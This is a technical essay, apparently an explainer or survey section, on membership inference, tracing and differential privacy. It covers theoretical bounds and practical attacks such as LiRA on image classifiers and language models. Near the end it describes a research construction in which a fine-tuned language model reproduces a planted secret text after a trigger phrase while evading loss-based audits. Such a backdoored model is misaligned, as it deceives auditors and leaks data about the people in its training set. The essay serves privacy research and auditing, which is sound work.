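Take an (ε, δ)-differentially private learner and a tracer that accuses a fresh example with probability at most ξ. To see how often the tracer can accuse the training example Z₁, imagine a second training run in which a fresh example replaces Z₁. Z₁ played no part in that run, so the tracer accuses it with probability at most ξ. The two training sets differ in only one example, so the definition of differential privacy limits the probability of an accusation in the real run to e^ε · ξ + δ. The same holds for every other training example. If the tracer correctly identifies m training examples on average, then

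m/n ≤ e^ε · ξ + δ.

Voitovych and colleagues state this bound, which holds for every distribution and every tracer. With ε = 0.1, ξ = 0.01 and δ = 1/n², the right side is about 1.1%. The tracer therefore identifies at most about 111 of 10,000 training examples on average, whereas random accusations would identify 100. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, the limit falls to about 0.01 examples on average, so the tracer identifies no examples in at least 98% of runs.

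The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the bound rules out a tracer that identifies everyone only if ξ is below about 1 in 3,000. Privacy audits use the same inequality in reverse. If a tracer exceeds the limit, the learner must be less private than its developer claimed.

### What privacy costs

Differential privacy reduces accuracy because hiding one example requires noise. Replacing one of n examples of length 1 moves their average by at most 2/n. A standard way to hide this change is to add independent Gaussian noise to each of the d coordinates, with a standard deviation of order 1/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. Across all d coordinates, the noise vector has length about √d/(εn). If the mean of the distribution is shorter than this, the noise hides its direction. With the loss −⟨θ, z⟩, the learner then misses most of the available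 reduction in risk, so its excess risk can be of order √d/(εn).

A cleverer private learner cannot improve on this by more than constants and logarithms. Levi and Dagan credit Bassily and colleagues (2019) with finding the best excess risk that private learners can guarantee in SCO. There are therefore two limits on the excess risk that a learner can guarantee on the hardest problems:

- The statistical limit, which applies to every learner, is of order 1/√n.
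- The private limit, which applies to differentially private learners, is of order 1/√n + √d/(εn).

With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, the statistical limit is about 0.01, and the private limit is about 0.1 if ε is about 1. Lowering ε to 0.1 would raise the private limit to about 1, which a learner can achieve by always returning θ = 0.

More data narrows the gap between the limits. The table ignores constants and uses d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1.

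| Training examples | Statistical limit | Private limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The gap closes once n reaches d. A private learner can also match the accuracy of a non-private one by using more examples. Reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples without privacy and 100,000 with it.

### Learners too accurate to be private

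With 10,000 examples, a learner that guarantees an excess risk of 0.03 on the hardest problems can't be differentially private, but we can infer little from that alone about how many people it exposes. For example, with δ = 1/n², a learner that publishes one randomly chosen record and protects the other 9,999 perfectly still violates differential privacy.

Voitovych and colleagues proved that learners in this gap expose far more than one example. Suppose α is at least of order 1/√n and at most of order

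√d / (n · √log(1/ξ)).

For α in the given range, there is a convex problem on which every α-learner is traceable, with a per-example false-positive rate of ξ and a recall of order 1/α². As in the theorem of Attias and colleagues, the distribution may depend on the learner. The upper end of the range is the private limit for constant ε, apart from the logarithm. The published version, *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025), calls this boundary a "sharp phase transition".

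In the example with n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, a false-positive rate of 0.001 puts the upper end of the range at about 0.04. Ignoring constants, the theorem then guarantees the following recall:

| Excess risk α | Training examples identified | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | All |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 11% |

Random accusation at the same rate would identify only 10. But at an excess risk of 0.1 or more, a private learner can expose almost nobody.

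The theorem does not cover values of α between 0.04 and 0.1. Allowing more false positives extends its range but makes the guaranteed recall less impressive. Near α = 0.1, the guaranteed recall is about 100 examples, which random accusation also achieves at a false-positive rate of 0.01. The boundary is therefore sharp only up to logarithmic factors.

Only learners whose accuracy is near the statistical limit must expose a constant fraction of their training set. A less accurate learner can train on a random subset of the data and reveal nothing about the remaining examples.

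### The trace value

Yueksel points out that fingerprinting underlies both the lower bounds for private learning and the tracing theorems. Voitovych and colleagues make the connection precise with a quantity they call the trace value.

They consider tracers that give each example a score φ(θ̂, z), scaled so that a fresh example's score has a spread of about 1 and extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve. The difference between the scores that two models give the same example must shrink in the same way as the models get closer. For each α-learner, they choose the tracer and distribution with the highest average score on training examples. The trace value T is the smallest result among all α-learners:

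T = inf over α-learners, sup over tracers, of E[(1/n) · Σᵢ φ(θ̂, Zᵢ)].

T is therefore roughly the number of standard deviations by which training examples stand out when the learner leaks as little as its accuracy allows. It leads to three results, each of which holds up to constants.

The tracer flags an example as training data if it scores at least T/2. A fresh example reaches this threshold with probability at most e^(−cT²), for some constant c. The training scores sum to nT on average, and the sum of their squares is at most of order n + d for any model. The counting argument of Attias and colleagues then gives an average recall of at least order n²T²/(n + d).

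If a fresh example replaces Z₁ in the training set, the expected score of Z₁ falls to that of a fresh example. For a differentially private learner, this fall is at most of order e^ε − 1, plus a term in δ that is usually negligible. A large T therefore rules out differential privacy with a small ε.

On every learning problem, T is at most of order √(d/n), because no model in the allowed set can correlate more strongly than this with n random examples.

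For the hard problem with ordinary vector length, a fingerprinting lemma shows that T is at least of order √d/(nα). With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, that lower bound is of order 0.1/α.

| Excess risk α | Trace value T | Guaranteed recall, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9,900 |

At α = 0.1, training examples stand out by only about one standard deviation, which is compatible with privacy at ε ≈ 1. The tracer's scores are then too noisy for reliable accusations, regardless of the recall formula's result. At α = 0.01, T reaches its maximum of √(d/n) = 10, the same separation as in the averaging example with n = 100 and d = 10,000.

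The maximum also shows why no learner can do better than 0.01. Since √d/(nα) is at most √(d/n), n must be at least of order 1/α², which is the ordinary sample complexity of SCO. On this problem, a learner that uses as few examples as possible must make them stand out about as much as any model could.

### Other ways of measuring length

These results use the ordinary length of a vector, but the best measure depends on the problem. The ℓp length of θ is

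(|θ₁|^p + |θ₂|^p + … + |θ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓ2 length is ordinary length. Limiting the ℓ1 length, the sum of the absolute values, suits models that rely on a few coordinates. For large p, the length depends mainly on the largest entries, so a model can use many coordinates at once. In ℓp SCO, models have an ℓp length of at most 1, and the loss changes by at most the ℓp distance that θ moves.

The table gives the results of Voitovych and colleagues for different values of p, when d is larger than n and ε is about 1. It omits constants and factors of log(1/ξ).

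| | p = 1 | 1 < p ≤ 2 | 2 < p < ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for learning | log(d)/α² | 1/α² | 1/α^p |
| Guaranteed recall | log(d)/α² | 1/α² | 1/(6α)^p |
| Highest α covered | d^0.49/n | √d/n | (d/n²)^(1/p) |
| Private limit | √(log(d)/n) + √d/n | 1/√n + √d/n | Unknown, but at least (d/n²)^(1/p) |

In every column, learners that use as few examples as possible must expose a constant fraction of them, but for p > 2 that constant shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 4, the factor of 6 inside the bracket divides the guaranteed recall by 1,296.

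The case p = 1 shows that a problem can be hard to learn without forcing a learner to expose its examples. Each example is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. One unknown coordinate has mean α, the others have mean 0, and the loss is −⟨θ, z⟩. Achieving an excess risk of α/3 takes on the order of log(d)/α² examples. A learner that minimises the training loss puts all its weight on the coordinate with the largest total in absolute value. This allows only 2d possible models, so even with a million coordinates the model reveals at most 21 bits about the training set. The model is also usually the best one for the whole population, and when it is, the choice of training examples has made no difference to it.

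Voitovych and colleagues prevent this by limiting each entry of θ to 1/s, with s = d^0.98. A good model must then spread its weight over many coordinates, and the learner may have to choose among an enormous number of models. The table has d^0.49 instead of √d because of this limit. With a million dimensions, the difference is only about 15%, and Voitovych and colleagues say the exact exponent is arbitrary.

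**For p > 2**, nobody yet knows the private limit, but the trace value gives a better lower bound on it. On the hardest problems, T is at least of order √d/(n(6α)^(p/2)) when d is larger than n. Privacy requires T to be at most of order ε, and solving for α gives

α ≥ order (d/(ε²n²))^(1/p).

For example, when p = 4, n = 10,000, d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1, the statistical limit is about 0.1. Ignoring constants, the earlier lower bounds for private learning are also 0.1, so they leave open whether privacy increases the excess risk at all. The new bound is about 0.32, so privacy at least triples the excess risk, up to constants.

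Voitovych and colleagues conjecture that this bound is tight. If it is, the boundary between privacy and tracing holds for every finite p. If it isn't, there may be learners for p > 2 that are neither private nor traceable on many examples. For p = ∞, private learners already come within a constant factor of the statistical limit, so the question doesn't arise.

### Fingerprinting sparse examples

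The hardest problems for p > 2 have sparse examples, in which most entries are zero. The usual fingerprinting lemma assumes that every coordinate of every example is +1 or −1, so Voitovych and colleagues proved a version for sparse data.

An example in their problem has k non-zero entries out of d. The procedure for generating one picks k coordinates at random, sets each to +1 or −1 with mean (d/k)μⱼ, and leaves the rest at zero. A coordinate is non-zero in only k/d of the examples, so its overall mean is μⱼ. The tracer's score uses only the non-zero coordinates of z:

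φ(θ, z) = Σ θⱼ · (zⱼ − (d/k)μⱼ), summed over the coordinates j where zⱼ ≠ 0.

The sparse fingerprinting lemma is then

E[Σᵢ φ(θ̂, Zᵢ)] = (2βd/k) · E⟨μ, θ̂⟩.

The means μⱼ are random, and β sets how closely they cluster around zero. When k = d and β = 1, this is the basic lemma with uniform means.

The proof considers one coordinate at a time. Conditional on which examples are non-zero in that coordinate, their values there are independent signs with the same mean, so the basic argument applies to those examples alone. A given accuracy requires the same total correlation even when fewer examples are non-zero in the coordinate. If k/d is 1% and n is 10,000, only about 100 examples are non-zero in each coordinate, and all the correlation there must come from them. A fresh example's score is also less noisy, because it sums k terms instead of d.

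Sparser examples are therefore easier to trace when p > 2. At p = 4, the lower bound on the trace value is proportional to k^(−1/4). But k can't be arbitrarily small, because the learner that always returns θ = 0 has an excess risk of at most (k/d)^(1/p) and so counts as accurate if the examples are too sparse. Voitovych and colleagues choose k = (6α)^p · d to prevent this. With p = 4 and α = 0.1, about 13% of the entries are non-zero.

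### Classification does not follow the same pattern

In binary classification, learners that can't be differentially private may still expose very few examples. The relevant measure of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds, which label points on a line 1 if they are above a cut-off and 0 otherwise, have v = 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

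Thresholds on the real line are easy to learn, but no differentially private learner can learn them, however many examples it has. Even so, unlike in stochastic convex optimisation, an accurate learner does not have to expose many people. The learner described by Steinke and Zakynthinou returns the smallest training example with label 1, which reveals less than two bits about which examples it used. This output is an exact copy of one person's data but contains very little about anyone else. Exposing one person is enough to violate differential privacy, but recall stays low because it counts how many people are exposed.

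Voitovych and colleagues prove a general version. For every class with VC dimension v, there is a learner with three properties:

- It uses the optimal number of examples.
- On every distribution, any tracer with a per-example false-positive rate of at most ξ/(n log n) has a recall of at most order v · log² n. Here ξ is below 0.1.
- If the class consists of thresholds, the recall is at most a constant.

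The theorem shows that such a learner exists, but not every accurate classifier is safe. For example, a learner could attach its whole training set to an accurate model, and a tracer would then identify everyone in that set.

The proof uses conditional mutual information (CMI). If a tracer with this false-positive rate recalls m examples on average, the learner's CMI is at least about m − 3ξ bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou had already shown that every such class has a learner whose CMI is at most of order v · log² n. For thresholds, the learner's CMI is two bits, so such a tracer can recall little more than two examples on average.

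The limit is useful only if n, the number of training examples, is much larger than v. If we ignore constants, the limit on recall for a class with v = 10 is about 1,900 out of a million training examples, or 0.2%. With 1,000 training examples, the limit is about 480, or almost half.

The false-positive rate in this theorem is very low, about one in two million with n = 10,000 and ξ = 0.05. This doesn't explain the difference from SCO. The SCO theorem depends on the false-positive rate only through √log(1/ξ), so the same rate would lower the highest α it covers by a factor of only about four.

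A more likely explanation is the number of examples that learning requires. In stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), a learner can succeed with far fewer examples than dimensions, and tracing becomes unavoidable in that range. A classifier that must work for every distribution needs more examples than the VC dimension, so it never learns in the corresponding range.

Classifiers designed for particular distributions can succeed with fewer examples but may then have to store many bits about their training data, as in the cluster problems of Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu.

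### From tracing to reconstruction

Levi and Dagan's basic attack turns tracing into reconstruction by running a membership test on every candidate in a list. The list contains N = n²/c candidates drawn from a distribution D on which the test works, where c is the failure probability the attacker will tolerate. The training examples are drawn uniformly at random from this list.

The list must be long enough that the n training examples are nearly always distinct, and short enough that the test is unlikely to produce any false positives. With N = n²/c candidates, the probability of a repeat among the training examples is at most about c/2. With a false-positive rate of c²/n² per candidate, the expected number of false positives is at most N · c²/n² = c. If the test detects a fraction q of the training examples on average, and c is much smaller than q, the attacker recovers about qn of them.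 With probability 1 − O(c), every example in the output is a training example.

Levi and Dagan's theorem assumes that the test still works when the data come from the list. In Attias and colleagues' linear problem, this assumption holds because draws from the list rarely repeat. Averaged over all possible lists, n draws without a repeat have the same distribution as n different examples drawn from D. The learner therefore leaks as much as it would on D, and the unused candidates behave like fresh examples.

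Tracing can work well on the average of 100 training examples in 20,000 dimensions. With c = 0.01, the list has a million candidates. The Hoeffding bound for the averaging tracer limits the false-positive rate to e^(−25), so the chance of any false positive on the list is below 1 in 70,000. The attacker almost certainly outputs exactly the 100 training examples. A differentially private learner with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/n² would prevent this. At a false-positive rate of c²/n², the limit on tracing allows an attacker to identify an average of only 0.01 training examples.

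The attacker starts with a list that contains every possible training example. This is like searching a national register for the patients of one clinic. The search reveals who the patients are but produces no record that the register didn't already contain.

Levi and Dagan try to remove this limitation with a distribution that has exponentially many possible examples. They divide the examples into n²/c categories. Each category divides most of the coordinates into d^(1/4) blocks, and all the entries in a block must have the same sign. The attacker knows the blocks for each category. Different combinations of signs give about 2^(d^(1/4)) examples per category, far too many to list. A few other coordinates, called pinned coordinates, have fixed signs meant to give the distribution the required mean.

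For each category, the attacker computes a weighted sum of the model's entries in each block, using weights like those in Attias and colleagues' proof. The sign of each sum becomes the sign of that block in the reconstructed example. If training on an example has shifted the model slightly towards it, the effect adds up over the many coordinates in a block, and the sum should have the right sign. The attacker then runs the membership test on the one example reconstructed for each category, which takes polynomial time.

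Levi and Dagan's theorem that this attack recovers order n training examples has demanding conditions:

- The distribution may depend on the learner, as in the tracing theorem of Attias and colleagues.
- The dimension must be at least of order n⁸ · log⁴(n/c). For 100 training examples, that is more than 10¹⁶ dimensions.
- The number of examples must be at most 1/(13,824α²).

With the last condition, the theorem covers no learners. By the fingerprinting argument, the scores of an accurate learner's training examples must add up to at least 2α on average. The weights in those scores are at most 144α², and the sum of n examples, after subtracting their mean, has a typical length of at most √n. The total score is therefore at most 144α²√n on average, so an accurate learner needs at least 1/(5,184α²) examples, which is more than the theorem allows.

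The pinned coordinates cause another problem. Each category pins a given coordinate with probability α/√d, and every entry has size 1/√d, so pinning can give a coordinate a mean of only about α/d. The proof requires means of up to 12α/√d, which is 12√d times larger. The distribution's actual mean is therefore almost zero, so a learner can return θ = 0 and be accurate on it while revealing nothing. The learner can remain accurate on other distributions by using the held-out comparison described earlier.

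The search through a list does not depend on this construction, so it remains valid. Exact reconstruction from exponentially many possible examples would need a different distribution, or at least a different way of setting its mean.

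## Whether the theorems describe trained networks

The tracing theorems cover convex problems with very many dimensions, and they show only that an accurate learner leaks information about its training data for some data distribution. A developer has to attack a particular network to find out how much it reveals about its training data. The best attacks on image classifiers can confidently identify some training images. Attacks do much worse on language models trained on a single pass through a huge dataset, although this depends on what the attacker knows and which examples it targets.

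### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

For an average of vectors, a good tracer can be derived from the formula for the average. Nobody has a comparable formula for how one training example changes a neural network, so the attack of Shokri and colleagues estimates the effect by training "shadow models" that imitate the target. The attacker needs to know the training method and have other data from the same distribution. Because the attacker chooses the shadow models' training sets, it can train a classifier to recognise from a model's outputs whether an example was in that model's training set. It then applies this classifier to the target's outputs.

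Shokri and colleagues' classifier works for one data distribution and one training algorithm, whereas the tracers in the theorems are "robust", meaning that they work against every sufficiently accurate algorithm (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026, *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*).

The loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues needs far less computation than shadow models, but it can't identify training examples with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested it on a network with 92% test accuracy that they had trained on half of CIFAR-10. On an equal mix of training images and other images, the attack classified 60% correctly. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack treats as the most likely to be training images, only 48% were. None of the 1% with the highest loss had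 been in the training set.

The problem is that some images are easy, and a network has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the network's loss on an image with the losses that other networks have on the same image. Their likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, has five steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the data, so that some samples contain the target example and others don't.
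2. Record each shadow model's loss on the target example, usually after a rescaling that brings the values closer to a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the example, and another to the losses of the models that did not.
4. Compute the target model's loss on the example and divide the height of the "trained on it" curve at that value by the height of the other curve.
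5. Accuse the example if this ratio is above a threshold.

For example, models trained without an odd photograph might have an average loss of 3 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while models trained with it average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target model's loss is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is about 600,000, which is very strong evidence that the photograph was in the training set. For an easy photograph, the averages might be 0.11 without training and 0.09 with it, with equal standard deviations. A loss of 0.1 then gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. An attacker using a single loss threshold would still classify the easy photograph as a training example more readily than the odd one, because its loss is lower.

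LiRA uses a ratio because, under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate catches more members. The lemma would apply in full if the attacker knew the probability of the whole trained model with and without the example. LiRA uses only the loss, and it assumes bell curves so that it has just four numbers to estimate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the attack may not be optimal if the real losses have a different shape. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that needs less computation because it does without the models trained on the target example.

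### Scoring an attack by its confident accusations

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. In the theorems, the false-positive rate is the per-example soundness ξ, and the true-positive rate is m/n, the share of the training set that the tracer identifies. The loss-threshold attack is 60% accurate on the CIFAR-10 network, but its true-positive rate is 0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identifies about ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks.

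Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if members are rare. Suppose that an attack identifies 10% of members at that rate. If half of the candidates are members, as in most experiments, 99% of its positive predictions are correct. If only 1% are members, about half of its positive predictions are wrong.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) think that earlier work overstated how well LiRA performs, partly for reasons of this kind and partly because it often attacked models that were overconfident on their training examples. When they assumed that members were rare and set the threshold with shadow models, LiRA's precision on models that generalise well fell from nearly perfect to much lower. Measures against overfitting removed most of LiRA's advantage without making the models less useful, which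 gives some support to the view that tracing is a symptom of overfitting. At the strictest thresholds, the set of examples identified as members also varied considerably between runs. Ranking examples by score was still informative, so Jebreel and colleagues recommend using LiRA to rank examples by risk and advise against relying on the few that a single run identifies.

### Misleading tests on language models

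Training a shadow model for a large language model takes about as much compute as training the model itself, so researchers first tried attacks that needed less compute. Most were variations on the loss threshold, and several researchers reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

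Many of these results came from flawed tests. Researchers often didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they used texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and texts from after it as non-members. Newer texts mention different people and events, so an attack can separate the two groups by the age of the texts, even if the model retains nothing about its training examples. The recall game rules this out by drawing both candidates from the same distribution. The same problem arises if members and non-members come from different sources. A simple check is whether a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart.

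Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, attacked models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they knew which texts were in the training data. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and in most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. Where attacks had appeared to succeed, Duan and colleagues traced the success to differences between the texts inside and outside the training data, such as the period they came from.

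They give two reasons for the poor results: the models were trained for only a few passes over a very large dataset, and the boundary between members and non-members is fuzzy. For example, a new article may repeat sentences from older ones, so it is unclear whether classifying it as a member would be a mistake. Homer and colleagues had a similar problem with relatives of DNA contributors.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on language models if the attacker combines weak evidence from many documents. If training on a document shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, nobody can tell from that score whether the model was trained on it. But over 1,000 independent documents, the average shift is about three standard errors. This could help a publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its whole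 archive, but it does little to expose somebody who wrote a single page.

### A strong attack on language models

It remained possible that the cheap attacks failed because they were cheap. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training over 4,000 models of the GPT-2 type, with between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, and attacking them with LiRA. For each experiment they took a pool of web texts and trained every model on a random half of it. Members and non-members therefore came from the same distribution, and the attacker knew which texts each reference model had seen. (Reference models are the same thing as shadow models.)

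Each attack used 128 reference models. Increasing the number from 1 to 8 had raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, but increasing it from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so more reference models would hardly have helped. In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once, with 20 tokens of text per parameter. An earlier study of scaling recommended this "Chinchilla" ratio as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

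| Parameters | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA scores better than guessing but below 0.7 at every model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at all sizes because they increased the data in proportion to the model, and they have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters.

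Departing from these training conditions made tracing easier. The attack's AUC on a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass over the data, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Ten passes raised the AUC on a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. At very low false-positive rates, though, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after more passes. With the training set fixed at 8.3 million texts, bigger models were easier to attack.

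The results for smaller training sets follow a less simple pattern. With one pass over the data and 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger sets. A model trained once on 50,000 texts has probably learnt very little, and the theorems don't require an inaccurate learner to reveal anything about its training data.

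An AUC of 0.68 also falls far short of sound tracing. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not. If these were the top scores in the whole pool of about 14 million texts, the attack identified 0.010% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.004%.

### Capacity and the size of the training set

Morris and colleagues attribute the weakness of such attacks to how little capacity a model has for each example. Their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter came from models trained on random strings. They also trained models on carefully deduplicated texts of 64 tokens, and found that the success of a loss threshold depends on the model's capacity divided by the number of texts. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members caught, and treat 0.5 as guessing. They fitted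 a curve to small models and used it to predict the results for two larger ones. The first column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Capacity per text | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

The predictions are accurate at both ends and up to nine points too high in the middle. By the same estimate, the Chinchilla-ratio models of Hayes and colleagues had about 72 bits per text, since their texts averaged 400 tokens. Their moderate AUCs are roughly in line with the middle row, although the attacks, text lengths and measures of success all differ.

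Large language models have far less capacity per text. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. If we divide that data into texts of 64 tokens, the model has about an eighth of a bit of capacity for each. They conclude that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably from the loss on an average text whether it was in the training set.

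The average doesn't show how a model divides its capacity among training texts. A model could store a few thousand unusual texts in full and almost nothing about the rest, and the F1 score would barely change. Gaucher and colleagues report that Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea found in 2020 that the chance of detecting a training example varies greatly from one example to another. This variation fits the image experiments of Feldman and Zhang, in which rare examples had a large effect on a few predictions. Because of it, auditors often plant "canaries", examples designed to be easy to detect, and measure the leak on those.

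Hayes and colleagues also found that longer texts, and texts that the model saw late in training, tended to be easier to identify as training examples. But for many texts, the chance that LiRA would classify them as members was close to one half, and the result could change with the order of the training data.

### How these networks differ from the convex problems

Some effects in the experiments go in the direction the convex theory predicts. Tracing from averages works better as the dimension d grows relative to the number of examples n, and attacks on language models work better with more parameters or fewer texts. But the size of the effect is very different. The 140-million-parameter model of Hayes and colleagues had 20 parameters per training text. If parameters acted like dimensions in the averaging example, the scores of members and non-members would be √20, or about 4.5, standard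 deviations apart. An AUC of 0.683 corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

One likely reason is that each training example in the averaging example has d independent random entries, whereas a web text is largely predictable from other texts, so training on it changes the model in some of the same ways that training on other texts would. The attack also uses only the model's loss. In the averaging example the loss is enough for tracing, but a network's parameters may contain evidence of membership that doesn't affect the loss on the example itself.

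The theorems need more dimensions than examples, so they may not apply, even loosely, to the largest training sets. The comparison depends on what we count as an example. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 30 times as many 64-token texts as it has parameters, but if we count 2,000-token documents, the two numbers are about equal.

The theorems can still apply to a learner that goes through the data only once. One pass of gradient descent on the loss −⟨θ, z⟩, with equal steps from zero, ends at a multiple of the average of the examples as long as it stays inside the unit ball. The examples are exactly as easy to trace from this model as from the average itself. Every example has the same weight in the model however early it came, whereas networks partly overwrite what they learnt from early examples. This may be one reason why a single pass protects networks better.

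The assumption about accuracy is harder to check. The theorems cover learners with low excess risk on every distribution in a family, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text, so nobody can calculate a language model's excess risk. Training methods for networks also don't guarantee low excess risk on every distribution. And a learner can sometimes have low excess risk without exposing many examples, as Voitovych and colleagues showed for binary classification. The theorems therefore don't determine how many training texts an attacker could identify from a given network, but they do make it unsafe to assume that good generalisation will keep the number low.

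### What the attacker has to know

Unlike the theoretical tracer, a real attacker has to estimate the data distribution from reference examples drawn from it. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, worked out how many the attacker needs when the "model" is a noisy average.

The data come from a bell-curve distribution in d dimensions, and the learner publishes the average of n examples plus random noise. The noise has the same shape as the data, scaled by a factor ρ < 1. An attacker who knows the distribution can trace if d is at least of order n + n²ρ². The best test is the inner-product tracer for averages, with less weight on directions in which the data vary a lot.

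If the attacker knows how much the data vary in each direction and lacks only the mean, at most order n reference examples are enough, and with a lot of noise it needs only 1/ρ². If it doesn't know the variation either, it needs at least order

n + n²ρ²

reference examples, however large d is. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about a million examples instead of 100. The attacker would need a hundred times as much data as the learner.

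The proof uses distributions with hidden directions in which the data vary enormously. These directions add large random terms to the inner product, which obscure the trace of a single example. The attacker has to find all the hidden directions to reduce their weight, and that requires at least as many reference examples as there are directions.

Attias and colleagues' distributions have independent entries with nearly equal variances, so this obstacle doesn't arise there. Levi and Dagan also find that, for the linear problem, their adversary can use samples from the distribution instead of knowing the distribution exactly, with polynomial overhead.

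This makes real attackers weaker than the theoretical one, but it also casts doubt on privacy audits. Practical attacks use their reference data only to set a threshold, which requires only on the order of n examples. Shadow models usually share a pool of about 2n examples, as in the experiments of Hayes and colleagues, and a larger pool would not improve an attack of this form. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman warn that audits may therefore underestimate what an attacker with plenty of data could do. Their result concerns noisy averages and an attacker who must handle a whole family of distributions and noise shapes, so it doesn't show that any particular network leaks more than LiRA detects.

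### Tracing without extraction, and extraction without tracing

Many people worry less about tracing than about a model printing its training data, but tracing can succeed on texts that the model is very unlikely to print. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had correctly ranked at the top. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Morris and colleagues found that membership inference scored higher than extraction in every case, and that its score could reach 0.97 when the extraction rate was zero. With enough training data, their models reproduced training texts no more often than unseen texts.

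Both studies used models of modest size, and Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates. Results differ for text that appears many times in a training set, and this repetition may be why Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce parts of a bestselling novel.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out what differential privacy guarantees against each risk. They measure memorisation by how much a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of the correct next token, rises on average when the text is in the training set. If the learner is ε-differentially private, this rise is at most

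tanh(ε/2),

which is 0.46 for ε = 1. If the text occurs twice, the limit is 0.63, and with ten copies it is 0.99, so the guarantee is worth very little for text that is repeated often.

For extraction, the limit depends on how easy the secret is to guess. If an attacker could guess it with probability κ without the model, then access to the model raises the chance of success to at most e^ε · κ. With ε = 1, the limit is about one in 400 billion for a random 40-bit password, and 27% for a secret that an attacker could guess one time in ten. Membership is even easier to guess, since the attacker in the recall game can guess it half the time. A privacy guarantee too weak to prevent tracing can therefore still prevent the extraction of passwords.

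Che and colleagues also prove that neither risk limits the other in general. Their first construction is a model that hides a secret text among decoys. At each step it gives equal probability to a few possible next tokens, one of which is correct. With two options at each of 50 steps, the text is one of 2⁵⁰ equally likely paths, so an attacker with one guess has a chance of about one in 10¹⁵ of extracting it, even with full access to the parameters. Tracing is still easy, because anyone who already has the text can check that it follows one of these paths, which a random text would almost never do.

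The reverse construction behaves like an ordinary model on every part of the secret text, so its losses can't be used to detect the text, but it prints the text word for word after a special trigger phrase. This resembles the secret-key algorithm of Yeom and colleagues, which also hid its leak from anyone without the key. Che and colleagues tried the construction on fine-tuned language models with over a billion parameters. One prompt recovered the planted text exactly, while standard loss-based audits detected no problem. Only someone who controls the training run, such as a dishonest developer, can build such a model, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces such leaks. The experiment matters when an auditor uses losses to check whether a developer has deleted a text.

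### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack gives an upper limit on the success of similar or weaker attacks under the same conditions. The experiments of Hayes and colleagues are valuable because they provide such a limit. If LiRA with 128 reference models can't reach an AUC of 0.7, a reported AUC of 0.8 on a comparable model is suspect when it comes from an attack that needs less compute. Their results don't limit the success of attacks that examine the parameters, use far more reference data or target unusual texts.

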